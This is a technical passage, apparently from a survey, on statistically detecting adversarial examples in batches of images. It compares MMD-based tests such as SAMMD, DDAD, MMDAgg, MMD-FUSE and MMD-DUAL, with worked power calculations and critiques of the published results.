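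The batch test can show that a batch contains adversarial inputs but not which ones they are, so "On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples" pairs it with a per-input detector, a classifier retrained with an extra output class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, this classifier put at least 99.8 per cent of FGSM examples with ε of 0.2 or more in the extra class, and 84 per cent of JSMA examples. Retraining reduced accuracy on clean digits from 99.2 per cent to between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent. According to a footnote, newer optimisation-based attacks, which take more computing time, evade the approach.

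### The failure on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the MMD test failed to detect adversarial CIFAR-10 images even with sets of 10,000, although the attack was not designed to evade it. Too little data is unlikely to explain the failure, since 10,000 images make up the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure but concluded that adversarial and clean images do differ in distribution, contrary to one interpretation of the result. They argued that earlier uses of the MMD had overlooked three problems: the Gaussian kernel was too weak, nobody had tuned it for test power, and adversarial inputs may depend on one another. Their replacement, the semantic-aware MMD test (SAMMD), addresses each problem.

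The kernel is weak because the perturbations are small compared with the distances between images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, the squared distance between two unrelated images is about 384. Changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only 3. If the direction of that change is unrelated to the difference between the two images, their similarity under a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic falls by about 0.4 per cent. The same perturbation is enough to change the classifier's output, so its effect must be large somewhere inside the classifier.

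### A kernel on semantic features

SAMMD therefore compares images mainly by their semantic features. Its kernel is

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε₀)·s(a, b) + ε₀]·q(a, b)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel applied to the semantic features of a and b, q is a Gaussian kernel applied to the images themselves, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget ε.)

Suppose ε₀ is 0.1 and two photographs of cats have a feature similarity of 0.9 and a pixel similarity of 0.6. Their score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.55. An attack on one photograph leaves the pixel similarity at about 0.6 but moves its features towards those of dogs, so the feature similarity drops to 0.1. The score is now (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.11. A kernel based only on pixels would give about 0.6 in both cases.

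The constant ε₀ keeps the kernel from relying entirely on the classifier. Two different images can have identical semantic features, and a kernel that used only s could not distinguish distributions that differ only in such images. When ε₀ is above zero, the kernel always includes some pixel comparison. The test still depends on the quality of the classifier's features and on an attack leaving traces in them.

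### Tuning the kernel for power

The kernel has three adjustable numbers: ε₀ and the scales of the two Gaussian kernels. The classifier itself stays fixed. Gao and colleagues choose the three numbers to maximise an estimate of

J = MMD²(P, Q)/σ

where σ is the noise of the MMD estimate when P and Q differ. The criterion comes from the large-sample power formula given earlier, Φ(√n·MMD²/σ − r/(√n·σ)) for n inputs on each side. As n grows, the first term dominates, and the kernel with the largest ratio has the most power.

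Maximising the MMD alone could select the less powerful kernel. Suppose kernel A gives a squared MMD of 0.04 with σ = 0.4, while kernel B gives 0.02 with σ = 0.1. Maximising the MMD would select A, but J is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. If r is 0.8 for both kernels and each sample has 100 inputs, the formula gives a power of 79 per cent for A and 88 per cent for B.

In small batches the ranking can reverse. With 25 inputs on each side, the same formula gives 54 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B. The expected distance under B is below the threshold, and low noise makes the estimate less likely to exceed it by chance. The formula is unreliable for such small samples, so these percentages only illustrate the problem. But J leaves out the threshold term, which is reasonable for hundreds of inputs and doubtful for 25.

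### Inputs that depend on one another

The third problem is that a permutation test controls the false-alarm rate only when the inputs are independent. Adversarial examples made from the same photograph are clearly related. Examples made from the classifier's own training images are also related, though less obviously, because each perturbation depends on the classifier, which depends on all the training images.

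To measure this dependence, Gao and colleagues used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. The two datasets described earlier, on which the ordinary MMD test raised too many false alarms, each represent one kind of dependence. A false alarm can occur only when the two sets being compared have the same distribution, so an experiment that measures false alarms has to use such sets, for example two sets of attacked images.

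In the one-score model, suppose that a batch contains four versions of each photograph and that the scores of any two versions of the same photograph have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 3ρ times its value for independent inputs. A threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 5 per cent gives 15 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and 20 per cent if ρ is 0.9. The batch size cancels out, so these rates are the same for batches of 40 and 1,000.

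Related inputs also raise the MMD statistic itself. For example, two sets of 48 images might each contain 12 photographs in four versions, with no photograph in both sets. Each image then has 3 close relatives among the 47 others in its own set and none in the other set, so about 6 per cent of the pairs within each set are nearly identical, but no cross pairs are. If the kernel value is 1 for close relatives and 0.4 for unrelated images, the unbiased estimate averages about 0.08 instead of zero. Shuffling scatters the relatives over both sets, which removes this excess from the shuffled values and makes the threshold too low. The real split then looks unusual even though both sets follow the same distribution.

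Dependence also makes measured power harder to interpret. If the adversarial set contains several versions of each photograph and the clean set does not, the test may reject partly because of the repetition.

### The wild bootstrap

SAMMD replaces the permutation test with a wild bootstrap, which simulates the noise in the statistic without breaking up the order of the data:

1. Give each input in a set a random weight, in order of arrival. The first weight is a standard normal draw. Each later one is wᵢ = e^(−1/l)·wᵢ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l))·zᵢ, where zᵢ is a fresh standard normal draw.
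2. Subtract the average weight, so that the weights in each set add up to zero.
3. Multiply every kernel value by the weights of its two inputs and compute the MMD from the results.
4. Repeat many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

With weights uᵢ for the reference inputs and vⱼ for the queries, step 3 computes

Σ uᵢuⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n² + Σ vᵢvⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/m² − 2 Σ uᵢvⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/nm

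The weights in each set add up to zero, so the set's average features cancel and only the fluctuations around that average remain. The simulated values therefore behave as though P and Q were equal, even when they are not.

The recursion in step 1 accounts for the dependence between inputs by correlating their weights. The correlation is e^(−1/l) between neighbouring weights and falls with distance. With l = 4, it is 0.78 between neighbours and 0.47 between weights three places apart. Related inputs that arrive together therefore get similar weights, so their fluctuations add up in the simulation as they do in the real statistic. If the weights were independent, the fluctuations would partly cancel and the threshold would again be too low.

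The method has two drawbacks for small batches. Unlike a permutation test, it reaches the intended false-alarm rate only as the samples grow. The simulation also needs enough variety in its weights. In a batch of ten with l = 4, the average of the ten weights (before step 2) varies as much as the average of two independent ones. A smaller l increases the variety but accounts for less dependence in the data.

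The wild bootstrap also depends on the order of the inputs. Related frames from a single camera arrive close together. If a service mixes the streams of a hundred cameras, related frames may be a hundred places apart, and a wild bootstrap with a small l will treat them as nearly independent. An operator who knows which inputs belong together could instead use a permutation test that keeps each group intact, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with mammograms.

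### Small sets, mixed sets and the cost of training

Gao and colleagues used sets of 500 inputs by default, ten times the size at which Grosse and colleagues confidently detected most of their attacks. Gao and colleagues also tested sets of 10 to 100 inputs and sets that mixed adversarial with clean images, but they published those results only as curves. The most useful exact figures for small mixed batches are therefore the later ones from Zhou and colleagues, quoted earlier.

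Under the scaling rule, 500 inputs with a 32 per cent adversarial share are equivalent to 50 inputs that are all adversarial. A test that detects adversarial inputs mixed with many clean ones in sets of 500, the default size, can therefore fail at the same adversarial share in sets of 50.

SAMMD also needs data to learn its kernel. It divides both the reference set and the batch into two parts, maximises J on one part and runs the test on the other. Without this division, it would tune the kernel to chance differences in the data and then count those differences as evidence. In the experiments, the training part had 500 clean and 500 adversarial images.

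An operator with a batch of 50 has far less data than that. If half of the batch goes to training, 25 queries remain for the test, and in the one-score model with a 20 per cent adversarial share the power falls from 41 to 26 per cent. For a fully adversarial batch of ten, it falls from 94 to 72 per cent. These figures assume that the kernel is as good as before, which is unlikely. At a 20 per cent share, the training half of the batch of 50 contains only five adversarial images, and SAMMD has to estimate both the MMD and its noise from them. Having only three numbers to tune helps, since a kernel with a trainable neural network would fit chance differences far more easily.

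The operator can avoid dividing the queries by training the kernel beforehand on adversarial examples from known attacks. This leaves all 50 queries for the test, but the detector again depends on known attacks. The test's power on ten queries is also hard to interpret without knowing how many adversarial images were used to train the kernel. If the kernel was trained on 500 images from the same attack, detecting a batch of ten adversarial queries uses 510 adversarial images in total.

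## DDAD, a 2025 defence that judges whole batches

Distributional-Discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense (*DDAD*; Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) trains the kernel in advance on a known attack. Earlier batch detectors discard a flagged batch, along with any clean images in it. DDAD instead tries to remove the perturbations and then classifies the images. This matters most in fields such as rare-disease imaging, where every image is hard to replace.

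The method is called DDAD in the preprint and DAD in *One Stone, Two Birds*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML. The figures below come from the preprint, whose tables differ slightly. For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, one gives 67.53 per cent and another 66.98 per cent.

### Training and operation

DDAD is built and run in four steps:

1. Train the kernel. DDAD uses SAMMD's kernel, which combines semantic features with pixels, and tunes it for power on clean images and adversarial examples from a known attack, the minimum-margin attack. On CIFAR-10 this usually takes less than a minute.
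2. Train a denoiser, a neural network that receives a perturbed image and returns a cleaned-up one. The classifier itself stays fixed.
3. Choose a threshold for the squared MMD, using clean and adversarial validation data.
4. In operation, compare each batch of 100 images with a reference set of clean ones. A batch below the threshold goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise every image in it goes through the denoiser first.

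The denoiser learns to minimise the MMD between clean and denoised images plus 0.01 times the classifier's loss on the denoised images. The classifier's loss is needed because a denoiser that turned cats into dogs and dogs into cats could leave the overall distribution, and therefore the MMD, unchanged.

Two details limit the detector. Zhang and colleagues write that they set the maximum false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, but they use a fixed threshold, so the guarantee of a permutation test does not apply. Their formula for the MMD also pairs each query with one reference image, which makes the reference set the same size as the batch. A batch of 100 therefore has an effective sample size of only 50. Using the general formula with 1,000 reference images would raise this to 91 without extra queries.

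### The argument that attackers face a dilemma

Zhang and colleagues support the design with a theorem. For a classifier with two classes, and perturbations that do not change the correct label, they prove that

error on adversarial inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + d₁

Here d₁ is a distance between the clean and adversarial distributions. It is twice the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who makes adversarial inputs look more like clean ones, to get past the detector, also limits the damage those inputs can do.

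The theorem quantifies the argument Grosse and colleagues started from. If a classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of clean inputs and every adversarial input, d₁ is at least 2 × (1 − 0.05) = 1.9, so a successful attack always causes a large shift as measured by d₁.

However, DDAD measures the MMD, which can be small even when d₁ is large. Suppose two distributions each consist of a single point, and the points are a distance δ apart. For any δ above zero, d₁ equals 2, because the set containing only the first point has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. But the MMD with a Gaussian kernel falls to zero as δ does. The theorem therefore does not prove that the detector is robust, since an attack might lower the MMD and still do full damage. Zhang and colleagues offer the theorem as a partial explanation of their experimental results.

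### What a false alarm costs

The denoiser is what makes false alarms expensive. On CIFAR-10, DDAD classified 94.16 per cent of clean images correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detector and denoised everything, that fell to 85.07 per cent. Each false alarm therefore costs about nine percentage points of accuracy on its batch, and if f is the false-alarm rate, accuracy on clean images is roughly

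94.16 − 9.09f

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent costs less than half a point overall, while a rate of 30 per cent costs nearly three.

This relation also explains the batch-size experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues varied the batch from 10 to 110 CIFAR-10 images and plotted accuracy on clean images. They found performance stable once the batch exceeded 100, and used batches of 100 in their main tests. With no adversarial images present, the detector's only possible error was a false alarm. A fixed threshold that suits 100 images raises false alarms on 10, so recalibrating it for each batch size might have removed much of the instability.

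The experiment does not show how many adversarial images DDAD needs to detect an attack. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in a test where they added DDAD to four classifiers whose training data had included adversarial examples. On a fully adversarial batch, DDAD can raise accuracy only by flagging the batch and denoising it. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points in batches of 25 and by 3.3 to 4.8 points in the largest batches. If denoising helps equally at every batch size, DDAD flagged the small batches only a quarter to two-fifths as often as the largest ones.

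On attacked images, the detector reduced accuracy. The main test attack was PGD+EOT, a version of PGD for defences that contain randomness, with a budget of 8/255. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.76 per cent with the denoiser alone and 67.53 per cent with the detector added. If the whole loss came from batches the detector missed, and every attack in those batches succeeded, the detector would have missed about 6 per cent of attacked batches. But the two accuracies come from different attacks, because Zhang and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defence being tested.

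The detector raises accuracy by 9.09 points on clean batches and lowers it by 4.23 points on fully adversarial ones. It therefore improves average accuracy as long as fewer than about 68 per cent of batches are adversarial, which is true of almost any service. An operator who considers a successful attack far worse than an ordinary mistake might still prefer to denoise everything.

### Accuracy in mixed batches

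Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of adversarial images in CIFAR-10 batches. The next table compares DDAD's accuracy over all images, clean and adversarial, with that of three alternatives. The adversarially trained classifier is the most robust of those in the comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies already given.

| Adversarial share | DDAD | Adversarially trained classifier | Every image denoised | No image denoised, every attack succeeds |
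|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.22% | 85.10% | 83.74% | 84.74% |
| 20% | 87.15% | 82.68% | 82.41% | 75.33% |
| 30% | 81.77% | 80.27% | 81.08% | 65.91% |
| 50% | 77.78% | 75.45% | 78.42% | 47.08% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 70.62% | 75.75% | 28.25% |
| 100% | 67.53% | 63.38% | 71.76% | 0% |

The adversarially trained classifier follows a straight line from 87.51 per cent on clean images to 63.38 per cent on adversarial ones. It handles each image separately, so the rest of the batch cannot affect its answer, and its accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The same is true of all six alternative defences that Zhang and colleagues list. Their figures fit the straight lines so exactly that they were probably calculated instead of measured. (One entry, 55.16, lies off its line and looks like a misprint for 51.16.)

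DDAD's accuracy drops by nearly ten points as the share of adversarial images in a batch rises from 10 to 30 per cent, then declines more slowly. Zhang and colleagues explain that at low shares the detector tends to pass the whole batch as clean, while from about 30 per cent onwards it flags the batch, which is then denoised. DDAD is more accurate than the adversarially trained classifier at every share, but from 50 per cent upwards, denoising every image would have been more accurate still.

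The explanation is plausible, but it does not fully account for the 91.22 per cent accuracy measured at a 10 per cent share. If every such batch passed as clean and every attack succeeded, accuracy would be 84.74 per cent. If every batch went through the denoiser, it would be about 83 or 84 per cent. Any mixture of these two outcomes would also fall well below the measured accuracy.

The unprotected classifier must therefore have labelled many of the adversarial images correctly. If all the batches passed as clean, the 90 clean images in each batch contributed 84.74 points and the 10 adversarial images contributed the other 6.48, so the classifier must have labelled about 65 per cent of the adversarial images correctly. Images made to fool the classifier after denoising do not necessarily fool it without denoising.

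A missed batch in this experiment therefore did far less harm than a missed attack usually does. Accuracy can stay high even when the detector misses most mixed batches, so the 91.22 per cent accuracy is no evidence that DDAD detects a 10 per cent share of adversarial inputs. The mixed-batch experiment does not include a detection rate, which would have measured this directly.

### How much the threshold matters

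For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy on clean images was 94.16 per cent at every threshold they tried, from 0.05 to 1.00. The 10,000 test images form only 100 batches, so flagging one clean batch would typically have lowered accuracy by about 0.09 points. Apparently no clean batch had a squared MMD between 0.05 and 1.00.

Accuracy under the main attack was 66.98 per cent for thresholds up to 0.70 and 64.75 per cent at 1.00. The small drop could mean that DDAD missed only a few batches at the higher threshold, or that it missed all of them and the unprotected classifier labelled 64.75 per cent of the images correctly. The second explanation would agree with the 65 per cent inferred from mixed batches, although that estimate is uncertain by about five points.

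Under a second attack, which limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to 0.5, accuracy was 73.40 per cent at thresholds up to 0.10 and 84.38 per cent at thresholds of 0.50 and above. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of batches sent to the denoiser. If the attacked images were the same at each threshold, accuracy rose because the detector passed adversarial batches as clean and the classifier handled them better without denoising. The main results include the higher figure as a success for the defence, although it may depend on the detector missing attacks.

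ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, left much less room for error. The attack there had a budget of 4/255.

| Thresholds tried | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 and 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 (chosen) and 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030, 0.040 and 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

As the threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.030, accuracy under attack falls from 53.75 per cent to 0.46 per cent. Nearly every adversarial batch must have had a squared MMD between those values, so at 0.030 they passed and the classifier got almost every image wrong. The single step in the other column suggests that the clean batches were also bunched together, between 0.015 and 0.020. If so, the two groups were at most 0.015 apart.

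Clean batches should average close to zero if they come from the same distribution as the reference set. One possible reason for the higher values is that Zhang and colleagues took the reference images from the training data, and a classifier may compute slightly different features for images it saw in training. Using reference images the classifier has never seen would avoid this problem.

Mixed batches are hard to detect because the gap between the clean and fully adversarial values is already narrow. The expected squared MMD curves upward as the adversarial share η grows, so it rises by at most a fraction η of that gap. At a share of 10 per cent, the rise is at most 0.0015, and most such batches would probably stay below the threshold of 0.020. Zhang and colleagues tested mixed batches only on CIFAR-10.

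By the same reasoning, the chosen threshold of 0.5 seems too high for DDAD to flag the mixed batches of CIFAR-10 images. Similarity scores under this kernel lie between 0 and 1, so the squared MMD cannot exceed 2. By the dilution rule, a batch that is 30 per cent adversarial averages at most 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, far below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' explanation that DDAD flags such batches works only with a much lower threshold. The value of 0.05 in their description of the test attack would fit.

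As the paper describes it, the attack raises the batch's MMD along with the classifier's error, which makes the batch easier to detect. The results under attack are therefore little evidence of how DDAD would perform against an attacker who is trying to evade the detector, and they cannot support the claim that the dilemma in the theorem protects DDAD in practice.

With that reservation, DDAD did better than the defences Zhang and colleagues compared it with. On ImageNet, it correctly classified 78.61 per cent of clean images and 53.85 per cent of attacked ones. The best alternative, which cleans images with a generative model, correctly classified 70.74 and 42.15 per cent. DDAD's figure for attacked images is less certain than its figure for clean ones, because it depends on how well the attack suited the defence.

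### Waiting for a full batch

Users usually send one image at a time, so Zhang and colleagues propose queuing images until there are enough for a batch, for example 50. They acknowledge that this makes users wait, but argue that the wait is short when traffic is heavy and that the gain in robustness justifies it.

With batches of 100, the size at which DDAD was found to be stable, the wait for a result depends almost entirely on how fast images arrive. At ten images a second, a batch fills in ten seconds and the average image waits about five. At one image a minute, filling a batch takes more than an hour and a half. Computation adds only about a third of a second per batch, since DDAD processed all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on a single graphics processor.

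It is less clear that waiting to fill a batch improves robustness. The denoiser needs no batch, and on its own it did better against attacks than the full system. Waiting does improve accuracy on clean images, because the detector lets clean batches skip the denoiser. A service that cannot wait could denoise every image immediately and accept a loss of nine points of accuracy on clean ones.

A shared queue also dilutes an attack. Suppose a service receives ten images a second, one of them from an attacking source. In the one-score model from earlier, ten images from that source alone give 94 per cent power and arrive in ten seconds. A shared queue, in which 10 per cent of the images are adversarial, needs 1,000 images for the same power, which takes 100 seconds. A separate queue for each source would therefore detect this attack ten times as fast, but it would make occasional users wait longer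 and would lose its advantage if the attacker used many accounts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using DDAD to clean a dataset before fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a new task). Because the data are already stored, an operator wouldn't have to wait for images to arrive, and could use batches of any size and group the images by source.

Zhang and colleagues call for statistics that can measure a shift from fewer samples in live traffic. They mention one candidate, the expected perturbation score, which averages a score over many perturbed copies of the same image. This method uses more information from each image, but they consider it slow to compute.

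### A measure that changes with batch size

Some alternatives to the MMD are no easier to use with small batches. Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, tested two measures developed to judge computer-generated images. Both start with a sphere around each reference image, just large enough to reach that image's fifth-nearest neighbour in the reference set.

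- Density counts how many spheres each query falls into, averages the counts and divides by five. Clean queries should give a value of about 1.
- Coverage is the fraction of spheres that contain at least one query.

Coverage rises with the number of queries even when nothing is wrong. A sphere contains no query only if the five images nearest to its centre, among all the other reference images and queries, are all reference images. For clean queries, the expected coverage is therefore about

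1 − (n/(n + m))⁵

With the 67,900 reference images that Venkatesh and Steinbach used for MNIST, this gives 0.7 per cent for a batch of 100 images and 14 per cent for 2,100. They measured 14 per cent for 2,100 images in one experiment, although some of their other values for clean images are higher than the formula predicts. An operator who compared a batch of 100 with a baseline from 2,100 images would see coverage fall sharply even without an attack. Venkatesh and Steinbach list this dependence on sample size as a shortcoming. Taking the baseline from clean batches of the same size solves the problem.

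Density avoids this problem because it is an average over queries. It also changes in proportion to the adversarial share, whereas the squared MMD changes with the square of the share. On MNIST, density was 1.01 for clean images and fell to 0.80, 0.59 and 0.39 when 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the images were adversarial examples from one attack.

However, the direction of the change varies. The same attack lowered density on MNIST but raised it from 0.83 to 10.12 on images of human tissue, so a detector has to detect changes in both directions. A stronger attack can also be harder to detect than a weaker one. As Venkatesh and Steinbach increased the perturbation in FGSM attacks on MNIST, density first rose above its clean value, then fell below it. The two values matched at ε = 0.38, so density alone cannot reveal an attack of that strength, however many images the batch contains.

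Venkatesh and Steinbach conclude that either measure could flag batches in which at least a quarter of the images are adversarial. They did not set a threshold or measure a false-alarm rate, and left the statistical test to later work.

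## Choosing and combining kernels to need fewer samples

Choosing a better kernel can make a shift detectable from fewer inputs. Much depends on the kernel's scale, or bandwidth. A narrow kernel responds mainly to small local differences between two distributions, and a wide one to broad differences. If the scale is wrong, the test can make almost no use of the data.

*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) uses a test case that shows how far off the median heuristic can be. P consists of four round clusters of points, one at each corner of a square with sides of length 40. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. Q is the same except that one cluster has a standard deviation of 1.3. Three-quarters of all pairs of points lie in different clusters, so the median heuristic gives a scale of about 40, although P and Q differ only at a scale of about 1.

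A Gaussian kernel at scale 1 gives a true squared MMD of about 0.0012. With 500 points on each side, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0011 when P = Q. At scale 40 the standard deviation is similar, 0.0013, but the true squared MMD is only 0.00000002, so the kernel would need tens of thousands of times as many points to detect the same difference.

Semantic features may have a similar layout, because a classifier gathers each class into a cluster. The median distance then mostly reflects how far apart the classes are, while an attack may change the features on a much smaller scale.

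### What it costs to split the data

An operator who doesn't know the right scale can search the data for the kernel that best separates the batch from the reference set. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out that running the test on the same inputs used to choose the kernel produces far too many false alarms. For example, if ten kernels give independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

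The usual remedy is to choose the kernel using one part of the data and run the test on the rest. SAMMD chooses its three adjustable numbers this way. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) does the same with a neural network inside the kernel, in a test called MMD-D.

Splitting a batch to train a kernel leaves fewer queries for the test, which lowers its power unless training improves the separation enough to compensate. In the one-score model, suppose a batch contains 40 queries, all adversarial, and a default kernel separates them from clean inputs by 0.3 standard deviations. Testing all 40 gives a power of 60 per cent. If the operator uses 20 of them to train the kernel and training does not improve the separation, power falls to 38 per cent. Training has to raise the separation to 0.42 to restore power to 60 per cent. If it doubles the separation to 0.6, power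 rises to 85 per cent.

A half-and-half split therefore helps only if training improves the separation by more than 41 per cent (a factor of √2). This threshold is the same for every batch size, but training on 20 queries is much less likely to reach it than training on 2,000. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* warns that a small training set gives a poor estimate of test power, so the kernel overfits. Training on only 30 per cent of the queries, as in one of the splits tested by Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, lowers the required improvement to 20 per cent but leaves only 12 queries to learn from in a batch of 40.

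Kübler and colleagues proposed using the full sample both to choose the kernel and to run the test, with a threshold that accounts for the choice. Biggs and colleagues write that this test has low power in practice. Later methods have used the full sample in other ways.

### Choosing kernels without looking at the labels

Biggs and colleagues point out that a permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee if the choice of kernel depends only on the pooled inputs, and not on which of them are queries. Shuffling the labels "reference" and "query" doesn't change the pool, so the kernel stays the same. This justifies the median heuristic and permits much more elaborate choices, such as training a neural network on the whole pool to compress and reconstruct images.

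This freedom is less useful when the reference set is much larger than the batch. With 1,000 reference images and 50 queries, 91 per cent of the pairs in the pool consist of two reference images, so the pool contains little information about an attack. The operator can still use the pool to list candidate kernels at many scales, then use the test to choose among them.

### MMDAgg

MMDAgg, which Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, introduced, runs a separate MMD test for each kernel on all the data and flags the batch if any of them rejects. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at α, each test has to be stricter than usual. The test with kernel k rejects if

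p-value for k ≤ u·wₖ

The weights wₖ are positive and add up to at most 1. An operator who expects a particular scale to matter can give it a larger weight, which makes its test less strict. The correction u is the same for all kernels, and the test finds it in three steps:

1. Shuffle the data many times and compute every kernel's statistic for each shuffle. These values give the threshold for each kernel at any level.
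2. Shuffle the data again, independently, and count how often at least one kernel exceeds its threshold for a trial value of u.
3. Search for the largest u at which this happens in no more than a fraction α of the second set of shuffles.

Schrab and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate then stays at or below α for samples of any size.

If the kernels behaved independently, twenty equally weighted tests would each need a significance level of about 0.25 per cent. In the one-score model, reaching 90 per cent power would then take 1.95 times as many inputs as a single test at 5 per cent with the best kernel, almost as many as a half-and-half split. But tests with kernels at neighbouring scales tend to reject the same samples, and the second set of shuffles accounts for this overlap. Schrab and colleagues combined up to 12,000 kernels without a measurable loss of power. That many independent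 tests would have needed nearly four times as many inputs as the single test.

Stricter levels also need more shuffles: a level of 0.25 per cent requires at least 399. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses MMDAgg as one of its comparison methods, with 1,999 resamples in each of the two rounds.

The theory behind MMDAgg concerns the smallest difference between two probability densities that a test can reliably detect. For densities in d dimensions whose difference has smoothness s, no test can make this shrink faster than

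(n + m)^(−2s/(4s + d))

as the samples grow. MMDAgg achieves this rate, except that n + m has to be divided by ln ln(n + m), which is only about 1.9 for 1,050 inputs. It does so without knowing s. The guarantee covers the worst case, however, and is very weak in high dimensions. With s = 1 and 512 semantic features, ten times as much data reduces the smallest detectable difference by less than 1 per cent. Good performance on images therefore depends on the difference being easier to find than the worst case.

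### MMD-FUSE

MMD-FUSE combines the kernels into one statistic and needs only one permutation test. With r equally weighted kernels and n inputs on each side, the statistic is

(1/λ) · log[(1/r) Σₖ exp(λ·MMD²ₖ/√Nₖ)]

Here Nₖ is the sum of the squared kernel values over all pairs in the pool, divided by n(n − 1). Dividing by √Nₖ makes kernels of different scales comparable. The formula is a soft maximum, which lies between the average and the largest of the normalised values. λ determines how close it comes to the largest. Biggs and colleagues set λ to √(n(n − 1)), which is nearly n.

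For example, if n = 50 and one of ten kernels has a normalised value of 0.08 while the others have zero, the statistic is 0.037 and the best kernel contributes 85 per cent of the sum. If all ten had a value of 0.08, the statistic would also be 0.08. The weighting therefore depends on the data, and agreement among kernels counts as extra evidence.

A plain maximum would also be valid if the test recomputed it for every shuffle. But *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) notes that the maximum increases as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant. This also raises the shuffled values, and therefore the threshold. For the soft maximum, Biggs and colleagues prove that the squared MMD needed for a given power contains a term of at most log r. That bound is 2.3 for ten kernels and 6.9 for a thousand, compared with 3.0 for the term that comes from setting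 α at 5 per cent.

The test controls false alarms because the list of kernels and every Nₖ depend only on the pool. The list contains Gaussian and Laplace kernels at ten scales each, from half the 5 per cent quantile of the pooled distances to twice the 95 per cent quantile. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) keeps the same soft maximum but replaces the MMD with a version that adapts to the size of the mean embeddings.

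Biggs and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later test set designed to follow the same distribution. Some tests used 2,021 images from each set without splitting them, while others used 1,000 from each set for training and 1,021 for testing.

| Test | Splits the data? | Power |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | No | 93.7% |
| MMDAgg | No | 88.3% |
| MMD-D (neural network in the kernel) | Yes | 74.4% |
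| MMD with the median heuristic | No | 67.8% |
| MMD with one optimised Gaussian kernel | Yes | 31.6% |

The median heuristic using all the data did much better than a single optimised scale using half of it. MMD-D did better than the median heuristic, so splitting the data can be worthwhile if training produces a good enough kernel.

In another experiment, on photographs of galaxies, one sample resembled a mixed batch because about 15 per cent of its images came from a class missing from the other sample. MMD-D overtook MMD-FUSE in this experiment as the number of images grew. Both experiments used hundreds or thousands of images, so they provide little evidence about batches of 50.

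### MMD-DUAL

*DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that adding kernels can reduce power. In one experiment, some random selections of five kernels did better than all twenty together. Pairing a strong kernel with a moderately strong one that measured something different also helped more than pairing it with a stronger one that measured nearly the same thing. But the kernel that differed most from it was too weak to help.

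This doesn't necessarily conflict with Schrab and colleagues' use of 12,000 kernels, because the methods combine evidence differently. In MMDAgg, one strong kernel is enough to detect a shift. The test with twenty kernels added up evidence from all of them, so weak kernels also added noise.

MMD-DUAL weights kernels by how their estimates vary together. Let U be the list of squared-MMD estimates for the kernels, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of nU when P = Q. The statistic is

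T = n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U

The weighting comes from *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), where it gave more power than MMDAgg against a range of differences. For two kernels whose estimates are u₁ and u₂ standard deviations above zero, with correlation ρ, it reduces to

T = (u₁² + u₂² − 2ρu₁u₂)/(1 − ρ²)

If both estimates are 2 and the kernels are uncorrelated, T is 8. If the correlation is 0.9, T is 4.2, barely more than the 4 that one kernel would give alone. With the same correlation, if the second estimate is 1 instead of 2, T rises to 7.4, because estimates from such highly correlated kernels rarely differ this much.

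Since T is built from squares, an unusually low estimate can raise it as much as an unusually high one. MMD-DUAL reduces this problem by using the training data to learn which direction to expect:

1. Split both samples in half.
2. On the training half, adjust the kernels to maximise T.
3. Convert the kernels' estimates into uncorrelated components and record whether each is positive or negative.
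4. Compute the components on the test half, discard any whose sign has changed, and add up the squares of the others.
5. Set the threshold with a wild bootstrap that repeats the selection in step 4 every time.

If P = Q, about half the components remain by chance, so the threshold falls to about half its usual value. If there is a real shift, the components that detect it tend to keep their signs, so the statistic falls less than the threshold does.

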